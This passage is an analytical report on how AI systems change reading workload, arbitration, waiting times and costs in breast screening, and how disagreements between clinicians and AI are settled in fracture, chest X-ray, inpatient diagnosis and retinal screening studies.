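| Workflow | Human reads | Recalls | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional read only | +6% | +11.3% | 11 more |
| Triage negatives only | −37% | −12.2% | No change |
| Triage negatives and additional read | −31% | −0.8% | 11 more |
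| Triage only, at its highest threshold | −44% | −5.8% | 1 fewer |

The largest reduction in workload matches the 44% fall in reads in MASAI. The combined workflow finds the 11 extra cancers, but its additional reads make the reduction six percentage points smaller. Raising the threshold for an additional read would lower the added workload from 6% to 4%, but the service would then miss one of the 11 cancers.

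The 31% saving falls to 25% if two people review each AI-only flag and to 19% if three do. These lower figures are more realistic for the many services that arbitrate in groups, as most of the English centres in Cooper and colleagues' data did. However, a half-minute review is counted as a full read in these figures, so they probably understate the time saved.

The AI system's exclusion criteria ruled out another 10.4% of examinations. If the women excluded had ordinary double reading, the savings would be about 28%, 22% and 17%. A software fault, which ended sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity, kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI system. A service that had given up its second readers would have had trouble reading those mammograms on time.

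### Total hours and senior hours

Total reading time can fall without reducing senior clinicians' workload. Kelly and colleagues point out that radiographers at some services read mammograms but don't arbitrate. If the AI system replaces a radiographer's reads, the service saves radiographers' time but uses more of its consultants' time.

Whether the AI system saves consultants time depends on what share of the replaced reads they used to do. At centre 1, the arbitration rate rose by 5.5 percentage points. If each arbitration takes as long as five reads, the extra work equals 27.5% of the second reads that the AI system removed, so consultants would save time only if they had done more than 27.5% of those reads. If each arbitration takes as long as 12.5 reads, the threshold rises to 69%. At centre 2, the thresholds are about 13% and 31%. These figures assume that consultants do all the arbitration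 and that nobody reorganises the first reads.

The burden of arbitration can fall on the most senior staff. In Lehnen and colleagues' study of a German screening unit, a programme director and two readers attended each consensus meeting. Double reading alone would have sent 1,403 cases to these meetings. Adding the AI system as a third reader increased this by 61%, to 2,264, and did not reduce the number of first-line reads.

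Lehnen and colleagues estimate that if the AI system had replaced one of the two readers, the meetings would have had 1,848 cases, 32% more. The unit would have done 15,356 fewer reads but had 445 more discussions. It would have saved time overall as long as each of the three people spent less time on each extra case than about 11 reads take. But the director would have saved time only if they had been doing enough of the replaced reads themselves.

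The German team also considered a different rule for choosing which AI findings to discuss, which would have included fewer weak calcifications and more possible masses. It would have increased the AI system's own referrals from 1,223 to 1,759 and caught five more cancers, all of which radiologists had already flagged. On these figures, the extra senior time would have found no additional cancers in a unit that kept both human readers, but it could be worthwhile in a unit that replaced one of them.

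### Why recalls matter more than reads

Reading is a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda and colleagues estimated that radiologists at Norway's 16 breast centres spent 6.5 person-years reading 247,122 screening examinations in 2024, or 9% of their total working time. Replacing one of the two readers would halve that, to about 3.3 person-years.

The last column below shows how far the rate of each later step could rise before it used up the saving.

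| Task | Radiologist time per case | Person-years in 2024 | Rise that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2 minutes | 6.5 | |
| Consensus | 12.5 minutes | 2.9 | From 7.2% to about 15.2% of women |
| Assessment after recall | 60 minutes | 6.2 | From 3.2% to about 4.9% of women |

Programmes can therefore handle many more extra arbitrations than extra recalls. An arbiter who spends a few minutes correctly dismissing a false alarm saves a colleague an hour in the assessment clinic, so hurrying arbitration could easily use more staff time than it saves.

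The same reasoning makes the result at centre 1 in London look better, because it recalled about 130 fewer women. At an hour each, that would save 130 hours of assessment, compared with a net saving of about 116 hours in reading, at 25 seconds a read and five reads per arbitration. Fewer recalls could therefore save at least as much staff time as fewer reads, but centre 2 had no such reduction in recalls.

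Even a large cut in reading would do little to end the shortage of radiologists. Halving the reading in Norway would free at most 4.5% of radiologists' time. If arbitrations also rose by 5.5 percentage points, as at centre 1, the net gain would be about 3.3% if each arbitration took as much time as five reads, and 1.4% if it took as much as 12.5. Hovda and colleagues suggest that the main benefit of AI may be finding more cancers rather than saving time.

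### Whether women wait longer

When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI system at 12 London screening sites, it finished reading a mammogram a median of 17.7 minutes after the screening. The first human reader took a median of 2.08 days, and a quarter of women waited more than 3.81 days.

Women wouldn't necessarily get their results two days sooner, because a first reader still has to look at the images when the AI system replaces the second reader. The woman avoids the wait for a second person to read them, but Kelly and colleagues didn't report how long that wait was. They also didn't measure how long women waited for arbitration or for their final results. The stopwatch in the Scottish study timed each review but not the case's wait in the queue, and Warren and colleagues' arbiters worked on old cases outside normal hours. The effect of AI on waiting times is therefore uncertain in all three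 studies.

Arbitration could cause delays even if total workload fell, because arbitrators may have only a fixed amount of time for it. Suppose a service screens 500 women a week and holds a one-hour arbitration meeting each week. At 132 seconds a case, the arbitrators can settle 27 cases per meeting. At the human arbitration rate from centre 1, about 19 cases arrive each week and the meeting finishes early. At the AI rate, 47 arrive and 20 are left over. After three weeks, the backlog is 60 cases, and a woman joining the queue waits more than two weeks. That alone is longer than a woman in England should wait between being screened and getting her result.

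A second weekly hour of arbitration would solve the problem in this example. The service would already be saving more than three hours of first-line reading a week, even at 25 seconds a read, but it would have to move some of that time into the arbiters' schedules.

Some of the women who wait for arbitration will have cancer. With AI, fewer women at centre 1 would go straight to the assessment clinic, because the two readers agreed on fewer recalls. More women with suspicious findings would therefore need an arbiter's decision before they could have further tests.

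Warren and colleagues suggest that a service could send women directly to assessment when the AI system is very confident. This would save arbitration time and shorten the wait, but it would give up the check that the EDITH trial requires for the highest scores. A compromise that keeps the check might be to arbitrate those cases first.

Old software could also cause delays. Kelly and colleagues interviewed nine English services, and eight relied on paper to track who should read a mammogram next. At the time of the study, the national screening software couldn't automatically record an AI result. It also required a reason for each recall, and the AI system didn't give one. Until this changes, staff may have to transfer results by hand.

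### Whether AI saves money

Hill and Roadevin simulated the lifetime costs and health of British women invited to screening from age 50. They took the relative accuracy of each reading arrangement from the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm and combined it with British data on screening and treatment. They measured health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health.

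| Who reads | Change in cost per woman | Change in QALYs per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | | | 1,545 |
| One person and the AI system | −£31 | +0.00019 | 1,506 |
| Two people and the AI system | +£73 | +0.00023 | 1,491 |
| The AI system alone | −£160 | +0.00009 | 1,535 |

Replacing one of the two human readers with the AI system saves money and adds the equivalent of about 1 hour 40 minutes in full health per woman. Adding the AI system to both human readers prevents the most deaths but costs about £317,000 per QALY, far above the £20,000 threshold that Hill and Roadevin used. That cost is a serious objection to using AI only for an additional read, though a design such as GEMINI's main workflow might offset the cost of the extra reviews by removing other reads.

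The cheapest option is to have no human reader. Its estimated health gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094. It is the preferred option in the model because it saves so much money, not because the evidence shows it is better for women.

The savings depend heavily on the cost of a human read. Hill and Roadevin use a staff cost of £25.11 per read, which accounts for staff mix, workload and arbitration, and an AI cost of £5.91 per screen, including the licence, computing and oversight. On those figures, replacing a human read with AI saves £19.20. If the arbitration rate rose by 5.5 percentage points, as at centre 1, and each arbitration cost as much as five reads, the extra arbitration would cost about £6.90 per screen and reduce the saving to about £12.30.

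But £25.11 is a lot for a task that takes about a minute. Hill and Roadevin give a radiologist's average salary as £113,962, which is about £1.50 a minute over the 1,260 working hours a year that Hovda and colleagues assume. At that price, the AI system would cost £4.40 more than the read it replaced, even before any extra arbitration. The true cost of a read is surely higher, since it also includes pensions, training and time between cases, but it would have to be about four times the salary figure for the AI system to break even on reading.

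*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* includes a scenario in which a hospital paid another company €4.80 per examination to read its mammograms. In this scenario, using AI increased the cost of screening by €31,752 in the modelled population, but it saved €28,120 overall once the model included the cost of treating cancer. The saving therefore depended on the effects of earlier detection rather than on cheaper reading.

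## Arbitration outside breast screening

In most of medicine, nobody routinely reads an examination a second time. If a hospital gives a lone reader an AI system and sends their disagreements to an arbiter, all the arbitration is extra work, which is justified only if it prevents mistakes. At the two London breast screening centres, by contrast, the AI system removed one human read per woman, which saved more work than the extra arbitrations added.

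### What changes without a second reader

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much work arbitration could involve. It compared BoneView, a fracture-detection program, with radiologists' reports on injured patients in Budapest. For 16 days in November 2023, the radiologists had no access to the software, and the researchers ran it on the X-rays later. For 13 days in February 2024, the radiologists could consult it if they wanted to. A normal examination counted as one case, and an abnormal one as one case per fracture. The software and the report differed on 182 of 1,174 cases in November and 144 of 1,143 in February, about 11 a day in both periods. Even the February rate of 12.6% is higher than the 9.4% at the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements.

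There is also less time for arbitration than in breast screening. Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues (2023) studied a hospital in Valenciennes, France, in *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution*. An emergency doctor there reads the X-ray and starts treatment, and a radiologist reports on it within 12 hours on working days and 24 hours at weekends. An arbiter working to that timetable could correct a missed wrist fracture by calling the patient back, but a patient with a suspected lung clot can't wait that long. For that patient, the hospital would need a senior clinician on call, or would have to let the first clinician act and use arbitration as a later check.

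Outside breast screening, an arbiter often has to decide more than whether to recall someone. In one patient in Budapest, BoneView drew a single box around two fractures, one in the tibia and one in the fibula. An arbiter would have to decide whether the miscount mattered, given that BoneView had found the injury. When there are many possible diagnoses, the clinician and the AI can also both be wrong in different ways. In the laryngeal study, both were wrong in about a fifth of disagreements, so an arbiter who could only choose between their answers would have been right at most about 80% of the time. Arbiters of open-ended diagnoses therefore need to be able to give a third answer.

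### Who was right about fractures

In November, the Budapest radiologists found 71 fractures that BoneView missed, and BoneView found 63 that the radiologists missed. In February, BoneView was ahead by 57 to 37, a gap that would occur by chance about one time in 20. The radiologists' sensitivity was close to 90% both times, while BoneView's rose from 87.8% to 93.5%. Letting radiologists see the software's output can't have changed that output, so the patients, or the expert's judgements about them, probably differed between the two months.

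BoneView's lead in February almost disappears when patients are counted instead of fractures. The published statistics imply that BoneView alone found a fracture in 20 patients and the radiologists alone found one in 18. Many of the other disputed fractures were probably in patients in whom both had found at least one fracture.

Nobody recorded when the radiologists used the software. In some of the 57 cases, a radiologist may have seen the alert and rejected it, and in others nobody may have looked at it. An arbiter could help when a radiologist has rejected an alert, but when nobody has looked, requiring radiologists to check the output would take less work than arbitration.

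*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) found a much more one-sided result. Seven British radiologists read 336 images from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones break easily. At least five of the seven disagreed with software made by Milvue in 86 cases, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. In those 76 cases, the software had missed a fracture 52 times and raised a false alarm 24 times.

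Parpaleix and colleagues tested an earlier version of the Milvue software against emergency doctors. The table compares the three studies. Its counts for Budapest and Valenciennes are derived from the published totals, and the Valenciennes figures include chest and joint problems as well as fractures.

| Who disagreed with the AI system | Disagreements | AI system right | AI system right, abnormality present | AI system right, no abnormality |
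|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest radiologists, no access to AI | 182 | 45% | 63 of 134 (47%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Budapest radiologists, AI available | 144 | 53% | 57 of 94 (61%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| Valenciennes emergency doctors | 349 | 44% | 32 of 69 (46%) | 123 of 280 (44%) |
| At least five of seven radiologists, brittle bones | 86 | 12% | 3 of 55 (5%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |

In the first three rows, the clinician and the AI system were each right about half the time. Which of them was right also depended less on whether the patient had the condition than it did among the consultants in Singapore, where the AI system was usually right about women with cancer and usually wrong about women without it.

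### Why the answers differ so much

Part of the explanation is how accurate each side is. If their errors are independent, the break-even formula for arbitration gives the share of disagreements in which the person is right. When both sides are accurate, a small change in the AI system's accuracy changes this share a lot. A radiologist who is right on 92% of cases would be right in 38% of disagreements with an AI system that is right on 95%, 56% with one that is right on 90%, and 79% with one that is right on 75%. In Budapest in November, the radiologists' accuracy was 92.4% and BoneView's was 90.7%. The formula gives 55%, the same as the actual share.

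For individual fractures in the children with brittle bones, accuracy was 76.3% for the average radiologist and 65.2% for the software. The formula gives 63%, compared with the 88% that Pauling and colleagues found. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from counting only disagreements in which at least five radiologists took the same side. If the radiologists' errors were fully independent, this requirement alone would raise the share from 63% to about 98%. Real radiologists share some errors, which would explain why the share was only 88%.

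The result also depends on the task. On the simpler question of whether an image showed any fracture, the average radiologist was right on 84.6% of images and the software on 82.1%. A single radiologist would then be right in about 54% of disagreements, much as in Budapest. The 76 of 86 result therefore doesn't justify always letting one radiologist overrule the software.

Case mix also affects the AI system's accuracy. Among ordinary children in Valenciennes, the Milvue software had a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 84.6%. Among children with brittle bones, these fell to 86.2% and 57.1% per examination. The two studies used different versions of the software and counted different findings, but Pauling and colleagues think the drop is probably due to the patients. Bones that have repeatedly broken and healed look unusual, and the developer had not specifically trained the software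 on such patients. Four in five of the fractures in the test were already healing.

An arbiter would therefore have been much more useful in Budapest than for the children with brittle bones. In Budapest in November, an arbiter who was right in 90% of disagreements would have raised accuracy from 92.4% to 97.8%. In the 86 disputes about brittle bones, an arbiter would have had to be right more than 88% of the time to improve on the majority of radiologists. A hospital could reasonably exclude such children from AI-triggered arbitration, much as the London centres' AI system excluded women with breast implants. It would also be sensible for the hospital to count who was right in its own disagreements before hiring an arbiter.

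The software still helped the radiologists who read the images of brittle bones. When they reread the images with its output, at least eight weeks later, their accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%. On their own they had reported too many fractures, and they withdrew many of these when the software marked nothing. Of the changes that brought a radiologist into agreement with the software on an image, 83% were correct. However, the radiologists also withdrew some real fractures, and sensitivity for individual fractures fell from 79.9% to 77.1%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Software can help a single expert even if arbitration usually goes against it when it disagrees with a majority of experts, since the cases on which five experts agree are probably not the ones where a single expert most needs advice.

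### When an expert's opinion is the right answer

In breast screening, a biopsy or years of follow-up can show whether the clinician or the AI was right. In the fracture studies, an expert decided this, mostly by looking at the same X-rays. In the Budapest study, the expert was a single musculoskeletal radiologist with nine years' experience.

In February, BoneView made 68 errors and the Budapest radiologists made 76. These add up to 144, the number of disagreements, so the expert never found both wrong about the same case. In Warren and colleagues' breast screening study, by contrast, the first reader and the AI system both missed about a third of cancers. Fractures may be easier to see than early cancers, but the expert may also have missed what the others missed. A CT scan might have revealed fractures that no one saw on the X-ray.

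These studies treat the expert who settles a disagreement as correct by definition, so they show how accurate an arbiter would have to be but don't measure how accurate real arbiters are.

### Emergency X-rays in Valenciennes

Parpaleix and colleagues studied 1,772 patients who had X-rays between July and October 2020, when the hospital's doctors were working without AI. An emergency doctor and a radiologist disagreed about roughly 190 of them. A senior radiologist with 12 years' experience settled these cases using the patients' records, without seeing any AI output. The senior radiologist agreed with the first radiologist in 172 cases and changed the first radiologist's diagnosis in 18.

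Always following the radiologist would therefore have been right in about 91% of these disagreements, so the arbiter could add little. The problem for patients was that the radiologist's opinion could arrive up to a day after the emergency doctor had acted.

The AI system could help by identifying which X-rays a radiologist should look at immediately. It was right in 155 of the 172 cases that the emergency doctors got wrong. It was also wrong in 194 cases that they got right. If the hospital had called a radiologist whenever the AI system and the emergency doctor disagreed, the radiologist would have looked at 349 examinations, about 20% of the total. These included 90% of the emergency doctors' mistakes.

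The two kinds of disagreement are not equally useful to review:

| Emergency doctor | AI system | Cases | AI system right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Abnormal | 189 | 32 (17%) |
| Abnormal | Normal | 160 | 123 (77%) |

The AI system was usually wrong when only it flagged an abnormality, and a radiologist would have to review about six of these cases to find one abnormality that the doctor had missed. It was usually right when only the doctor reported an abnormality, so reviewing those cases promptly might spare many patients an unnecessary plaster cast or hospital visit. A hospital short of radiologists might still start with the 189 cases that only the AI system flagged, because a missed fracture or collapsed lung is generally worse than unnecessary treatment.

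In another 17 cases, the doctor and the AI system made the same mistake, and only the routine radiology report would have caught it. The hospital would therefore still need that report even if it used AI to decide which X-rays were urgent.

All this assumes that the emergency doctors would have made the same decisions with the software running. The researchers also excluded more than half of the patients because a report was missing. Parpaleix co-founded Milvue, which supplied the software, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

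### Which findings people and AI systems dispute

A chest X-ray can show several problems at once, and disagreements are more common for some than for others. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays by 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. They compared how often the human readers disagreed with one another, how often they disagreed with three AI models (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5), and how often the models disagreed with one another.

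| Finding | Between people | Between people and AI | Between AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| Fluid around the lung | 29.8% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Partial lung collapse (atelectasis) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Enlarged heart | 29.1% | 27.9% | 37.4% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 35.1% | 28.5% | 33.1% |
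| Pneumonia | 32.6% | 20.0% | 28.1% |
| Overall | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% |

Overall, people disagreed with the models about as often as they disagreed with one another. But the models disagreed with people about whether an X-ray was normal far more often than people disagreed with one another about it, and this is the disagreement most likely to overload an arbiter. The models agreed with one another fairly often on this question, so a second AI model would be a poor arbiter of such cases, as it would tend to agree with the first.

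The comparison is rough because the rates for people come from 300 X-rays and the other two columns from 604 X-rays in different collections, so differences between the images could explain some of the gaps. The 37.6% for pneumothorax is also hard to reconcile with another result from the same project. Across 22,712 X-rays with more than one reader, agreement on pneumothorax scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Readers could open the original radiology report after about two minutes, which probably made them agree more.

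On that scale, agreement on pneumonia was only 0.30. Sharma and colleagues attribute most disagreement between readers to vague definitions rather than to rare conditions. If two people mean different things by "pneumonia", an arbiter can choose a definition but can't show that either of them misread the X-ray. The hospital would do better to agree on a definition first, so that the arbiter sees only the cases where readers disagree about the image itself.

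### Hospital inpatients and senior tie-breakers

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreements over whole diagnoses at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The researchers gave ten language models from late 2025 the notes, test results and scans of patients who had already left the hospital. Pairs of specialists diagnosed 300 of these patients from the same records, before seeing what the ward doctors or a model had concluded.

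The researchers had chosen 161 of the 300 patients because the models disagreed strongly with the ward doctors about them, so the specialists were in effect arbitrating. Three language models then scored every diagnosis from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the specialists' diagnosis and how safe it would have been to act on. On these 161 patients, the ten models averaged 3.01 and the ward doctors 2.39, so the specialists' conclusions were closer to the models'. On the other 139, chosen mostly at random, the averages were 3.20 and 2.63. The ward doctors had worked under pressure, and their notes often left out the alternative diagnoses that counted towards the score.

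The researchers then asked whether the specialists might have been wrong. They picked the 20 patients, 10 adults and 10 children, on whom the models had agreed least with the specialists. The two most senior panels reviewed these cases with both the specialists' and the models' diagnoses available, and made a new diagnosis for each patient. The three scoring models used the new diagnoses as the correct answers.

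| Whose diagnosis | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, the highest-scoring model | 3.29 | 3.01 to 3.61 |
| The original specialists | 2.57 | 2.33 to 2.79 |
| The ward doctors | 2.25 | 2.07 to 2.45 |

Nine of the ten models had a higher average score than the specialists, but the lead was clear for only two. GPT-5.1 did almost as well on these 20 patients as on the full 300, where it scored 3.35. In many of the cases where the models seemed to have failed, the specialists may have been wrong instead.

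Twenty cases can't show that language models are generally better than specialists. Every model disagreed with the specialists on these patients, so any mistakes the specialists made would be concentrated here, and they would probably score much better on the other 280. The senior panels also saw the models' diagnoses before making their own, and a confident, well-argued answer could have swayed them. The original specialists followed a better procedure because they made their diagnoses before seeing any other opinion.

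Another weakness is that all three models that scored the answers were among the ten under test. Bassett and colleagues found no sign that the models favoured their own answers, but they might still give higher scores to diagnoses written the way a language model would write them. An average score also doesn't show how many of the 20 disputes each side won.

While analysing the 20 cases, the researchers discovered that the models had received the radiology reports as images too small to read. They reran every case with legible reports, and the models' scores rose by about 6% on average. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the senior panels had presumably seen diagnoses from the faulty run, whereas the published scores come from the corrected one. But it also shows that arbitration can be useful beyond the individual patient, since examining disagreements closely can expose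 a technical fault.

Reviewing every patient this way would be expensive. A pair of specialists cost about $40 per case, while GPT-5 Mini, which scored within 5% of the best model, cost about 2 cents. A hospital with few specialists could use a cheap model to find cases where it disagrees with the ward doctors, and send only those to specialists. The hospital would first have to find out how often the model and the ward doctors agreed on a wrong diagnosis, because no specialist would review those cases.

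### Eye screening with and without people

In screening for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina and can cause blindness, experts often check an AI system during testing. In the Indian study *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models*, an optometrist and an ophthalmologist graded the same photographs, and a senior retinal specialist settled their disagreements. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, people regraded every photograph that the AI systems had assessed. Both studies used the experts' grades as a standard for measuring accuracy, rather than to settle disputes over patients' care.

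Some clinics routinely let an AI system decide alone. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2018. The system reads photographs of the retina in primary care, and no doctor reviews them at the time. If it finds disease, the patient goes to a specialist. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it.

In the approval trials, with 900 patients, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If 200 of every 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would correctly refer about 174 of them and wrongly refer about 74 healthy people. The specialist can overrule the false alarms, much as an arbiter would, but never sees the roughly 26 patients whose disease the system missed. A clinic without access to an ophthalmologist might accept that, because the alternative could be no screening.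 The manufacturer accepts liability under contract, which partly answers Kempt and Nagel's concern that nobody would be responsible for the AI system's mistakes.
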